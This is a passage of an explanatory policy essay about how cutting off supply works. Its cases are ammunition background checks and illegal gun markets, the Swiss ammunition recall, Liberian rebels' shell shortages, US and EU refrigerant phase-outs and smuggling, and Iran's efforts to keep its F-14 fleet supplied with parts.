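Research in Chicago gives a better idea of what happens when people can't buy from a shop. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig, Venkatesh and Braga, 2007) draws on interviews with gang members, gun dealers, thieves, police and teenagers, and on surveys of people under arrest in 22 cities. Chicago banned handguns at the time, and Illinois required a state licence to buy guns or ammunition. The researchers found that the illegal market worked badly. Guns that cost $50 to $100 in a shop sold for $250 to $400 on the street. Buyers often paid a broker another $30 to $50, and 30 to 40 percent of attempted deals through brokers still failed. Ammunition was also expensive and hard to find. Gangs could get guns more easily, but their leaders mostly lent or rented them to their own members, because shootings attracted police and hurt the drug trade.

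So restricting legal sales can make it harder to get a gun illegally. But Chicago still had several hundred murders a year, most of them committed with guns. The study describes how the market worked but does not estimate how many shootings the ammunition rules prevented.

One later study does estimate the effect of ammunition checks, but its estimate is hard to believe. *Firearm Legislation and Firearm Mortality in the USA* (Kalesan et al., 2016) compared gun death rates across the 50 states in 2010 with 25 kinds of state gun law. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the gun death rate was 82 percent lower in states that required background checks for ammunition than in states without them. They projected that a national requirement would cut the gun death rate from about 10 per 100,000 people to about 2.

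An effect of that size is implausible because most American gun deaths are suicides, many by people who have owned a gun for years and could pass any check. Only a handful of states had such a requirement, and 50 states are too few to separate the effects of 25 laws from one another and from other differences between states. The study also compared states at one point in time, so it could not show whether deaths fell after a state introduced checks. It was done too early to include California's system or New York's.

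There appears to be no credible causal estimate of the effect of California's or New York's checks on ammunition buyers, and the timing makes one difficult to produce. California's checks had been running for less than nine months when the pandemic began, and gun sales and murders both jumped across the country in 2020. New York's began while murders were falling nationally. A researcher could compare either state with similar states that had no checks, but would need to be confident that the pandemic and its aftermath affected them all in the same way.

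### Getting cartridges without passing a check

Even a perfect check at the counter covers only new purchases. Nobody keeps a register of the ammunition already in people's homes, so no one knows how much there is. Californians also had plenty of time to stock up, since they voted for the checks in November 2016 and could buy ammunition without one until July 2019.

Cartridges in those reserves usually still fire after several decades if they are kept cool and dry, and collectors regularly shoot ammunition left over from the Second World War. Heat and damp spoil cartridges sooner.

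Some gun owners make their own ammunition by reloading fired cartridges. A hobbyist can reuse the brass case several times, using a hand press to fit a new primer (the small cap that ignites the powder), powder and bullet. California's checks do not apply to these parts because its definition of ammunition covers only loaded cartridges. Reloading takes equipment and patience, and is mainly a way for keen target shooters to save money. It also depends on factory-made primers, because primers are hard to make safely at home. A state could require the same check for primers, but one packet of 100 would still be enough for 100 cartridges.

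The simplest way round the check is a *straw purchase*, in which someone with a clean record buys for someone without one. This is illegal, but it takes only one willing friend or girlfriend, who passes the check like any other customer. Because an approved buyer can take any quantity, one person can supply many others. Street prices would show how hard such buyers are to find, which is one reason the Chicago research is useful. People can also drive to a neighbouring state and bring cartridges back, which is illegal too, but there is no routine inspection at the border.

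Each of these routes suits somebody who plans ahead. The check is most likely to stop a person who is barred from having guns, has no cartridges, acts on impulse and doesn't know anybody who would help. The Los Angeles logs show that such people exist, but it's impossible to tell from California's counts how many of them the check has stopped. It also turns away about one buyer in nine, often for reasons that have nothing to do with danger.

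### A recall in Switzerland and a shortage in Liberia

Switzerland went further than checking buyers and took back ammunition it had issued to soldiers. Its army relies on part-time soldiers, who keep their rifles at home between periods of service. They also used to keep a sealed tin of 50 cartridges there, so that they could fight their way to their units if war broke out. In 2007 the government decided to stop issuing the tins and collect those already issued. By early 2011 the army had recovered more than 99 percent of them.

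Few American officials could carry out a similar recall. The Swiss army owned the cartridges, knew which soldiers had them and already inspected the tins for broken seals. It could also deal with soldiers through their chain of command. Ammunition that people have bought for themselves is much harder to trace.

The recall also left the rifles usable, because Swiss gun owners could still buy cartridges that fitted them and shooting ranges sold army ammunition for practice. In November 2007, a recruit who had just finished training shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at a bus stop in Zurich with his army rifle. He had stolen the ammunition during his training, rather than taking it from a tin issued for his home.

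It is unclear whether the recall prevented any deaths, and no study appears to isolate its effect. The best Swiss evidence concerns guns. A 2003 reform cut the size of the army by about half, so fewer men kept army rifles at home. Reisch and colleagues (2013), writing in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, compared suicide rates before and after the reform among men aged 18 to 43, with women and older men as comparison groups. Gun suicides among the younger men fell, and the researchers estimated that suicides by other methods offset only 22 percent of the reduction. Removing the sealed tins of ammunition from homes might have a similar effect, because someone in a crisis who has to go out and buy a cartridge may think again. But this is a guess about ammunition based on a study of rifles, and it applies only to homes with no other cartridges.

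An ammunition shortage had much more visible effects in Liberia. In June and July 2003, the rebel group Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy attacked the capital, Monrovia, three times. Human Rights Watch investigated where the group's weapons came from in *Weapons Sanctions, Military Supplies, and Human Suffering* (2003). The rebels had mortars, tubes that lob explosive shells over buildings, but they ran short of shells and had to hold back between attacks. Fresh supplies then reached them through neighbouring Guinea, in breach of a United Nations arms embargo. In July they resumed shelling Monrovia, which was crowded with people who had fled there for safety.

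For the rebels, a shortage of shells mattered within days. Keeping a street or a bridge under fire takes shells every hour, and when they run out the other side can move up, dig in or bring in supplies. A force with 600 shells that fires 100 a day runs out in six days. It can make them last longer by firing less, but that also reduces the harm to the city. Someone planning a single shooting needs only a few cartridges and loses almost nothing by waiting a week.

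Heavy ammunition is also harder to move unnoticed. A typical medium mortar shell weighs about 4 kilograms, so a thousand weigh about 4 tonnes before packing. Moving that much takes lorries or an aircraft, usually some official help, and a route that somebody can watch. A box of 50 pistol cartridges weighs a little over half a kilogram and fits in a coat pocket.

The embargo still failed when the rebels most needed shells, because Guinea's government was willing to break it. The shelling killed many civilians before West African peacekeepers began arriving in August. Keeping those shells from the rebels would have meant preventing one government from passing them on. That would have been diplomatically hard, but a far smaller task than finding every box of cartridges in California.

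## Shrinking the supply of old refrigerants

Governments phasing out old refrigerants had an easier job than California has with ammunition. California has to check buyers one at a time because most are allowed to buy and a few are not. With refrigerants, the goal was for everybody to stop using them eventually, and a small number of chemical companies made them, so governments could limit supply at the factory and the port and leave people's machines alone.

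A cooling machine pumps refrigerant round a closed loop. The refrigerant evaporates where the machine takes in heat and condenses where it releases heat. This cycle doesn't use up the refrigerant, so a household refrigerator with welded pipes can run for decades on the gas the factory put in. Other machines leak. Car air conditioners have rubber hoses and a compressor that shakes with the engine, and supermarket systems have long runs of pipe with many joints. Machines also lose gas during installation, repair and disposal, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Analysis of the U.S. Hydrofluorocarbon Reclamation Market* (2024).

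If an air conditioner holds 4 kilograms of refrigerant and loses a tenth of it each year, the owner has to buy 400 grams a year. Fixing the leak cuts that to almost nothing without reducing the cooling. That suits the government too, because the damage comes from escaping gas.

EPA implements the American caps through *allowances*, which it described in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), a rule on one family of refrigerants. Each allowance lets a company make or import one kilogram of a particular gas within one calendar year. A manufacturer has to use both production and consumption allowances, while an importer needs only consumption allowances. A company that exports gas can claim its consumption allowances back.

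EPA gives companies allowances in proportion to their past business. In a year when EPA issues 25 percent of baseline, a company with a baseline of 100,000 kilograms gets allowances for 25,000 kilograms. Companies can trade these allowances with each other.

"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports. It measures gas entering the national market, so a cylinder counts as consumed even if it sits in a warehouse for ten years. A cap on consumption therefore does not limit how much gas owners put into their machines.

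### CFC-12 and 80 million older cars

CFC-12, which DuPont sold as Freon, was the refrigerant in nearly all American car air conditioners until the early 1990s. The federal government first taxed it. By June 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, and the wholesale price had risen from $1 in the 1980s to between $8 and $10, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic*. The government then banned making or importing it from 1 January 1996.

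A year later, 80 million vehicles built before 1994 were still on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. The Justice Department thought the legal stockpile would last two years. After that, owners could have their cars converted to a safer refrigerant for up to $300.

Drivers could convert their cars to another refrigerant, which limited what they would pay to keep an old system going. One Manhattan repair shop told The Christian Science Monitor that it charged at least $300 to get a car's air conditioning working again, up from $100, partly because it had to buy recycling equipment and get its mechanics licensed. At that price a driver might as well convert. But someone with a slow leak might need only a pound or two of CFC-12, which cost far less than a conversion even at $20 a pound. These drivers had a good reason to stay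 with CFC-12, and smugglers could supply them.

Smugglers bought CFC-12 abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sold it for up to ten times that. It was cheap because the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before their controls began, and because Russia was still making it. The American tax widened the price gap, so smuggling was profitable even while production was still legal.

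At 1995 wholesale prices, the gas in a shipping container of 1,000 30-pound cylinders would have been worth $180,000 to $240,000 more in the United States than it cost abroad. This helps explain the bribe in a case that went to trial in Miami that March. Two men had paid a customs broker $24,750 to make it look as if a container of CFCs that landed in New Jersey was going on to Venezuela, and had promised $33,000 for each later container. The jury, the first to consider such charges under the Clean Air Act, convicted them. Prosecutors had brought the first indictment of this kind in January, involving 100 tons of CFC-12, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994; the year is a misprint in the original).

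By the mid-1990s, customs officials ranked refrigerant as the second most valuable illegal import in the port of Miami, after cocaine. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates the trade undercover. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that at least 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, came in during 1996 alone. That was enough to refill nearly 7 million cars of the period from empty, at roughly three pounds each. In about three years the authorities seized 1.5 million pounds, or 3 to 4 percent of what they thought had come in.

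Many smugglers exploited the rules on recycled gas. Countries that had banned new CFCs still allowed trade in used ones, because recycling kept old machines going without new production. But new gas looks the same as recycled gas, and a false certificate is cheap. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which had no programme for recovering them. A Singapore trader told the Environmental Investigation Agency that people in South Africa were putting new CFCs into mine refrigeration equipment, immediately removing them and selling them to the United States as used. A German smuggling ring was caught partly because its "recycled" gas was too clean, and a Chinese exporter offered the agency's investigators gas that it would deliberately make less pure.

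In January 1997 the government announced charges against 15 people in six cities. Customs officials said smugglers were moving from Miami to the Mexican border, much as drug traffickers had. Between 1998 and mid-2003, courts convicted 119 defendants and imposed $40 million in fines.

The Environmental Investigation Agency says these prosecutions were an effective deterrent. They probably helped, but the market was shrinking anyway as people scrapped or converted their older cars.

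A DuPont manager complained in 1995 that the black market was "slowing the entire process" of switching to alternatives. DuPont had an interest in the switch because it sold the alternatives, but the point is sound, since cheap smuggled gas made it easier to put off a conversion. The delay could last only as long as the cars, however, and most of them would be gone within 15 years.

### HCFC-22 in home air conditioners

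Many buildings and food shops replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, but much less. The Montreal Protocol countries treated HCFCs as a temporary substitute and agreed to phase them out later. The most important HCFC was HCFC-22, the usual refrigerant in American home air conditioners.

From 1 January 2010, the EPA rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) banned the sale of new appliances containing HCFC-22 and allowed companies to use newly made HCFC-22 only to service older machines. This largely stopped the stock of machines using HCFC-22 from growing, although manufacturers could still ship outdoor units without refrigerant to replace broken ones in old systems.

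EPA then reduced the supply in steps. It allowed 110 million pounds (about 50,000 tonnes) of new HCFC-22 in 2010, according to the trade paper ACHR News (2009), and 23,100 tonnes in 2014. EPA's *Overview of the Final Rule for HCFC Allowances in 2015-2019* lists annual limits of 10,000, 8,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000 tonnes for those five years, and zero for 2020.

### How EPA estimated what old machines needed

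To decide how much gas to allow, EPA needed to know how much the remaining machines would lose. It used a computer model called the Vintaging Model, which treats each year's sales of equipment as a separate vintage. For each vintage, the yearly servicing need is roughly

machines still running × gas in each machine × share lost per year.

Suppose Americans bought a million air conditioners in 2000, each holding 3 kilograms of refrigerant and leaking a tenth of it a year. If 600,000 were still running in 2015, they would need 180 tonnes that year to replace what leaked. The model adds up this demand for every type of equipment and year of purchase.

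To encourage recovery, EPA deliberately allowed less new gas than the estimated need. For 2010 it issued allowances for 80 percent of that need, expecting reused, recycled and reclaimed gas to cover the other 20 percent, and it planned to widen the gap to 29 percent by 2014. If new gas is scarce, used gas is worth money, so a technician is less likely to let it escape when scrapping a machine. Knowingly venting it was already illegal, but a technician working on a roof was unlikely to be seen doing it.

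A court partly overturned the 2010 plan because of how EPA had treated earlier trades between companies. In the new version, EPA set the allowances for 2012 to 2014 almost 30 percent below those in the original plan.

EPA did not know how much gas companies had in storage. It had guessed between 22,700 and 45,500 tonnes, but when it asked nine large companies in 2013, they alone reported about 62,000 tonnes at the end of 2011 and 51,000 a year later. EPA's model also seems to have overestimated the need. EPA describes the 10,000 tonnes for 2015 as less than a quarter of modelled need, which must therefore have been more than 40,000 tonnes.

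Actual use is roughly the new gas entering the market plus reclaimed gas, adjusted for changes in the nine companies' stocks. By this estimate, use fell from about 40,000 tonnes in 2012 to 30,000 in 2013. Some of that drop may not reflect lower use, because prices were high in 2012 and contractors reportedly bought cylinders to store. The average for the two years was about 35,000 tonnes, and the number of machines was falling.

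Environmental groups and recycling companies argued that with so much in storage, EPA should allow no new HCFC-22 from 2015. They said the generous allowances for 2012 to 2014 had cut the price by 50 to 60 percent from its 2013 peak. One reclaimer said the price it could pay for used gas had dropped to as little as $1 a pound.

EPA refused, mainly because it didn't want to push people into giving up working equipment early. Owners might also have refilled their machines with substitutes, which tended to make the machines less efficient and mostly warmed the climate more than HCFC-22 did. EPA added that companies had planned for new supply until 2019. But it did choose the lowest starting figure it had formally proposed, 10,000 tonnes instead of the 13,700 it originally preferred, and gave the large stockpile as one reason.

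### How far recycled gas stretched the supply

*Reclaiming* means cleaning used refrigerant to the purity of new gas so that a company can sell it again. The amounts below come from EPA's *Refrigerant Reclamation Summary 2000-2022* (2023), converted from pounds. They leave out gas that technicians clean and put back into the same owner's equipment, so total reuse was higher.

| Year | New HCFC-22 allowed (tonnes) | HCFC-22 reclaimed (tonnes) |
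|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23,100 | 3,550 |
| 2015 | 10,000 | 3,540 |
| 2016 | 8,000 | 4,270 |
| 2017 | 6,000 | 3,940 |
| 2018 | 4,000 | 3,650 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 3,550 |
| 2020 | 0 | 3,250 |
| 2021 | 0 | 2,850 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2,580 |

EPA hoped that scarcity would encourage recovery, but reclaiming showed no lasting rise as the allowances fell. It rose by a fifth in 2016 but was back to its 2015 level by 2019. The highest figure since 2000 was about 4,560 tonnes in 2008, before the tight limits began. The big stockpile may be the reason, since it kept new gas available and held the price down. Reclaiming might also have fallen sharply without the cuts, because there were fewer old machines to recover gas from.

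Reclaimed gas was a minor source of HCFC-22 before 2020, although EPA's *Summary of Refrigerant Reclamation Trends* credits it with keeping old equipment supplied throughout the phase-out. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2019, owners could draw on about 54,000 tonnes in the nine companies' storage, 53,100 tonnes of new allowances and 22,500 tonnes of reclaimed gas, so reclaiming supplied about a sixth of the total.

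After production for the American market stopped, the only legal sources of resupply were reclaimed gas and what remained in storage. Reclaimed gas came to nearly 8,700 tonnes over the next three years. As in the run-down model, a fairly small yearly flow can keep a shrinking stock going for a long time. ACHR News reported around the time of the cut-off that most experts expected no shortage soon.

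Judging by the cases that reached court, smuggling was also less of a problem than with CFC-12. In 2010 a company called Kroy was convicted of importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 worth almost $4 million, or about $4.30 a pound, far below the top prices for smuggled CFC-12.

### HFCs in the United States

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many machines. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2020 law requires the United States to cut HFC production and consumption to 15 percent of past levels by 2036. The cap was 90 percent in 2022 and 2023, is 60 percent from 2024 to 2028, and falls to 30 percent in 2029.

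Companies stocked up on HFCs before the allocation program began. The supply entering the American market rose by 150 percent between 2020 and 2021, according to EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). Some of that gas was still leaving storage in 2025, when companies exported part of it to get allowances for gases they could sell more easily.

EPA weights the HFC allowances by how much each gas warms the climate, so a company can sell more gas if it switches to one that causes less warming. Supply has shifted accordingly between the two HFCs that each make up half of R-410A, the blend that replaced HCFC-22 in most new home air conditioners. Between 2022 and 2025, supply of HFC-125 fell from about 40,000 tonnes to 19,000. Supply of HFC-32, which causes about a fifth as much warming per kilogram, rose from 27,000 to 42,000 tonnes as manufacturers began using it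 alone or in newer blends. The 2025 figures are preliminary.

Existing machines still need the old refrigerants. EPA expects R-410A and R-404A (a blend used in supermarkets) to remain a large part of demand, measured by warming effect, until 2035.

Reclaimed gas can't yet fill much of that need. Reclaimers processed 9.1 million pounds of HFCs in 2023, up from 5.4 million in 2021, but in 2022 reclaimed HFCs equalled only about 3 percent of new consumption, measured by warming effect. In 2020, they made up 1.6 percent of HFCs sold, according to ACHR News' *EPA Sees Uptick in HFC Reclamation*. EPA attributes the low share to mixed or contaminated cylinders, the cost of shipping gas to the few plants that can clean it, and leaks that leave less to recover. Newer blends are also harder to separate.

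In 2026 the rules on new equipment became the main dispute. EPA had restricted the use of HFCs in new machines, but in May it issued a rule that gave companies more time to stop using them in commercial refrigeration. Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026), as did the Natural Resources Defense Council (Gray, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*, 2026).

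Industry groups also sued, arguing that the delay hurt manufacturers that had already paid to comply (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, sued because it thought the rollback didn't go far enough (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

The delay leaves the cap in the 2020 law unchanged. Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, reported that the Supreme Court declined in June to hear a challenge to EPA's power under that law. So companies can build more machines that need HFCs while the supply of HFCs keeps falling, which will probably make servicing more expensive in the 2030s. The HCFC-22 plan did the reverse and stopped new machines before the deepest cuts in gas.

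### Servicing bans and smuggling in Europe

The European Union began reducing its HFC supply in 2015 and also restricted what owners could put into existing machines. Since 2020, its rules have prohibited servicing larger refrigeration systems with new gas that has more than 2,500 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. A 2024 regulation extended this ban to smaller refrigeration systems in 2025 and to air conditioners and heat pumps in 2026. Owners can still use recycled or reclaimed gas until 2030 for refrigeration and 2032 for air conditioning, and there are exceptions for military equipment and for cooling to very low temperatures.

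A servicing ban targets the worst gases more precisely than a general cap does. R-404A, with about 3,900 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, is well above the limit, while R-410A, at about 2,100, is below it. The exemption for reclaimed gas also guarantees reclaimers some customers. But it gives smugglers the same chance they had with CFC-12 to sell new gas as reclaimed, since a supermarket that buys a cylinder labelled "reclaimed" may have no easy way to check the label.

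Smuggling in Europe had already grown by then. The European cap dropped to 63 percent in 2018, and prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their original level. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that criminals were moving cylinders into the EU in vans and passenger coaches and bribing border officials. Between 2018 and 2020, European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of refrigerant. In 2022, a Spanish operation led to 27 arrests and the seizure of another 111 tonnes, worth €11 million.

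The United States set up its own HFC smuggling task force in 2021, before its first cut in HFC supply. In the first year, the task force stopped illegal imports with a warming effect equal to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is only about 430 tonnes of gas if it was all R-410A.

### Why the phase-outs worked

The phase-outs were meant to replace old machines in an orderly way and reduce the gas reaching the air. By that standard they have worked well so far, at least for the ozone-depleting gases. Luke Western and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that ozone-depleting chlorine from HCFCs in the atmosphere had peaked in 2021, five years earlier than scientists had expected. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

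Cutting off refills for old machines accounts for only part of the success. Governments also banned CFCs in new machines, spray cans and foam, which prevented a great deal of gas from being made. The refill limits gave owners a reason to fix leaks and save used gas, but this effect was probably modest for HCFC-22, since reclamation stayed flat.

EPA could monitor American HFC production closely because so few companies made the gas. In 2024, four companies accounted for over 99 percent of production under the general allowances. Factories abroad were much harder to control. China's CFC production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, and some of it went to smugglers. The Montreal Protocol's fund later paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years ahead of schedule. Paying to close a factory can cut off smuggled gas that customs officers would otherwise have to look for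 at every port.

Owners also gave up very little by switching, because a new air conditioner cools a house as well as an old one and usually uses less electricity. Chemical companies could sell the replacement gases and equipment makers could sell new machines, so both had a reason to support the change. That is why some of them went to court in 2026 to defend the rules.

Finally, the old machines wore out. EPA only had to keep supply from growing again while people replaced their cars and air conditioners for ordinary reasons. A few old machines still run. The United States banned new CFC-12 in 1996, and reclaimers still processed about 30 tonnes of it in 2022, down from 760 tonnes in 2000. This remaining use was acceptable because a small and shrinking number of old machines does little harm to the ozone layer.

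## Cutting off spare parts for one air force

Unlike owners of old air conditioners, who could buy new ones, Iran couldn't easily replace its American-built fighters after the United States stopped supplying its air force in 1979. Other sellers didn't fill the gap. *Iran's Air Force* (1984), a formerly top-secret CIA assessment, describes failed deals with Libya and China. Iran therefore had good reason to do almost anything to keep its old aircraft flying.

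The best of them was the F-14 Tomcat, a two-seat fighter that Grumman built for the US Navy. It had a powerful radar and carried the Phoenix, a missile for shooting down aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight. The Shah wanted a fighter that could deter Soviet aircraft from flying over Iran, and President Nixon agreed to sell him the F-14. Iran was the only foreign country to fly it. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), an NPR story, Iran received 79 F-14s with a maintenance package and ten years' worth of spare parts.

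After the revolution, Iran's new government at first considered selling the F-14s back. Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979, and President Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and the F-14s became essential to Iran's defence. An Iranian trade agent wrote to Grumman's London office in 1981 to ask for parts, but the US government refused to license the sale, according to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*.

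### How many could still fly

The CIA's *Iran* (May 1980) predicted that few if any of the F-14s would be airworthy after the end of that year. Analysts had assumed the decline would continue at the same rate, but the war with Iraq gave Iran a reason to reverse it. The government had jailed or dismissed many F-14 pilots because it doubted their loyalty. In Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, one of them, a captain called Javad, said a close friend had arrested him at gunpoint in front of his family. When the war began, the government released him to fly. Within days of the first clashes, about a dozen F-14s were back in service.

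Later estimates differ by a factor of three or more, partly because people counted different things. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) used overhead images to count aircraft that seemed able to fly, and assumed that aircraft inside shelters were out of service if there was no visible activity around them. Smithsonian magazine relied heavily on Iranian pilots. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy and Tom Cooper, an Austrian analyst and author of books on the Iranian F-14s, gave their figures to NPR. Two estimates from the late 2010s come from the magazine Combat Aircraft and from a FlightGlobal survey that appears in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019).

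| Date | F-14s in working order | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | about 30 of 76 | CIA, September 1984 |
| Early in the war | about 60 (Iran's aim) | Smithsonian magazine |
| End of 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA, March 1984 |
| Mid-1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA, September 1984 |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| During the war, 1980–88 | 20 to 30 | Nadimi, in Michigan Public |
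| About 2018 | about 45 of 62, "in varying states" | Combat Aircraft |
| 2019 | about 24 | FlightGlobal, in The National Interest |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | Cooper, in Michigan Public |

The CIA got its figure of 30 for September 1980 by assuming that 40 percent of the fleet was ready, so the figure is less reliable than it looks. For 1984, Smithsonian magazine's figure is about three times the CIA's. The CIA may have missed working aircraft inside shelters, while the pilots had some reason to make their force look good. Smithsonian magazine also reports that about 40 percent of the fleet was combat-ready on average. That would be roughly 28 of 70 aircraft, which fits Nadimi's range. The high figure for 2018 probably includes aircraft that could take off but lacked working radar or weapons.

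Nobody's figures show the fleet back at full strength after 1979, and nobody's show it at zero before 2026.

### Stripping some aircraft to fly others

Iran responded mainly by cannibalization, taking parts from some machines to keep others working. Nadimi says many of the F-14s became "hangar queens", aircraft that stayed on the ground and supplied parts to the 20 or 30 that flew.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 25 of the 79 aircraft fly and the other 54 are grounded and used for parts. Each flying aircraft wears out one set of hard-to-replace parts every ten years, or 0.1 sets a year, and each grounded aircraft yields one set. The flying aircraft then use 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 sets a year, so the grounded aircraft can supply them for 54 / 2.5 = 21.6 years.

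By the run-down formula, buying even one set a year on the black market would extend the supply of parts to 36 years, while flying twice as much would cut it to 10.8. The air force can also make the parts last much longer by accepting a smaller fleet. If it parks five more aircraft at the start, it gains five donors and uses only 2 sets a year, so the parts last 29.5 years.

Real donor aircraft run out of some parts before others. Once mechanics have taken the last good radar, the remaining wheels and wing panels don't help much. By September 1984, after only four years of war, the CIA believed that Iran had nearly exhausted the parts on its cannibalized fighters of all types. The F-14s kept flying for four more decades, so either the CIA was too pessimistic or Iran found parts elsewhere.

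Iran's mechanics may also have become better at using what they had. The number of working aircraft rose slightly in the second half of 1983, although CIA analysts had expected it to fall. The analysts had no evidence of new parts from abroad and guessed that Iran had organised its cannibalization better. They also suggested that Iran might have started flying aircraft with some equipment out of order, which would increase the count without improving the air force much.

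### Making, buying and stealing parts

Iran also began a programme to copy foreign parts and make them at home, which it called a "self-sufficiency jihad". In 1984 the state aircraft company was trying to make engine parts for the F-4, an older fighter, with Swiss and Filipino help, but had little success. By 2007 Iran could make only about 15 percent of F-14 parts, according to a US customs official cited in *Iran Buys Surplus U.S. Military Hardware*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News.

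Iran could buy tyres and seats through brokers fairly easily, because many aircraft use similar ones and governments didn't watch them closely. It also got some electronics at inflated prices. The CIA found that F-14 parts were almost impossible to buy, because only the United States made them. Advanced chips are also attractive targets for export controls because very few companies can make them.

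But the US Navy was flying hundreds of F-14s, so parts could be stolen from its supplies. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating the theft of F-14 parts from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk for shipment to Iran. In 1998 an Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to trying to smuggle parts and got five years in prison. An Iranian captain told Smithsonian magazine that American technicians had sabotaged 16 Phoenix missiles before leaving in 1979, and that Iran later repaired all of them with parts stolen from the Navy.

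The supply of Phoenix missiles limited Iran more than the supply of aircraft did. Iran fired almost all of its Phoenix missiles during the war, according to Nadimi. The rest needed thermal batteries, which power a missile in flight, and Iran stopped using the Phoenix in 1986 because it had run out of these batteries. Its engineers adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, so that an aircraft could fire it. The F-14 kept its radar and gun but lost the long-range weapon that had made it special.

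The American government also broke its own embargo. In 1985 and 1986, in what became the Iran–Contra affair, officials in the Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to receive antitank missiles and parts for its Hawk batteries, hoping that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* says Iran also received F-14 parts, but it gives no source, and the antitank missiles and Hawk parts are much better documented.

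### Why the Pentagon shredded its own F-14s

When the US Navy retired the F-14 in 2006, Iran became the only country that still wanted parts to keep it flying. The Pentagon was about to send tens of thousands of F-14 parts to its surplus office, which sold unneeded equipment to the public.

Iran's buyers already knew about the surplus office. In December 2000, customs agents searched a warehouse in Bakersfield, California, belonging to Multicore, which prosecutors called a front company for Iran. The agents seized F-14 parts that had come from Pentagon surplus sales. After two Multicore officers went to prison, customs returned the parts to the Pentagon, which sold them again. In 2005, agents investigating another suspected Iranian front found the same parts with the customs evidence labels still attached.

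Congress's auditors found that an outsider could buy F-14 parts. Using a false identity, they bought a dozen microcircuits for the plane from the surplus website. When the Defense Department phoned to ask why the buyer had no Social Security number or credit history, the auditors sent a fake utility bill and said the buyer was a victim of identity theft.

The Pentagon promised tighter controls in July 2006, and GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) found that these mostly worked. But in February 2007 the Pentagon's contractor sold about 1,400 parts that would fit an F-14. Officials had decided to restrict those parts but hadn't properly updated the software that screened sales. When they tried to get the parts back, some customers denied receiving them.

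Sorting the parts was difficult because most weren't specific to the F-14. Of the aircraft's 76,000 parts, about 60 percent were general hardware such as nuts and bolts, and about 10,000 were unique to it. The Pentagon at first planned to destroy the unique parts and sell many of the rest. It suspended all sales of F-14 parts after the Associated Press investigation in January 2007.

The military also had whole F-14s in storage. Its base for retired aircraft in Tucson, Arizona, held 165 at the last count, according to CBS News' *Shredding F-14s To Keep Parts From Iran*. In the hypothetical example above, 165 extra donors would keep 25 aircraft flying for another 66 years. The Pentagon paid a contractor about $900,000 to destroy the first 23, or roughly $39,000 for each aircraft, which had originally cost about $38 million. Machines cut and shredded each one within a working day, and workers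 used torches on the landing gear because it was too strong for the shredder.

HeraldNet's *F-14s torn apart to deny Iran parts* (2007) reported that national security experts thought shredding the Navy's retired F-14s had more symbolic than practical value. They may have been right, since Iran had by then kept some of its own fleet going for 28 years without access to those aircraft. But the measure was unusually selective, and the United States gave up little by it. While the Navy flew F-14s, the country needed a steady supply of the same parts it was trying to keep from Iran. After the Navy stopped, hardly anyone else except museums had a use for the parts being destroyed.

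### What the Israeli strikes destroyed

In June 2025 Israel attacked the F-14s directly. On 16 June its military said it had destroyed two at an airport in Tehran (Amiton, 2025, *Israel Destroys Iranian F-14 Jets at Tehran Airport, Thwarts Drone Launch*). Five days later it said it had struck three more in central Iran (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

It isn't clear that all five could fly. *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* (2025), an entry in an anonymous online database, describes the two in Tehran as unable to fly but valuable for their parts. Another *Iran F-14 Fleet Update* describes at least one of the other three as apparently operational. Bombing a grounded F-14 removes a source of spare parts, as shredding one in Arizona does, although Iran already owned the bombed aircraft.

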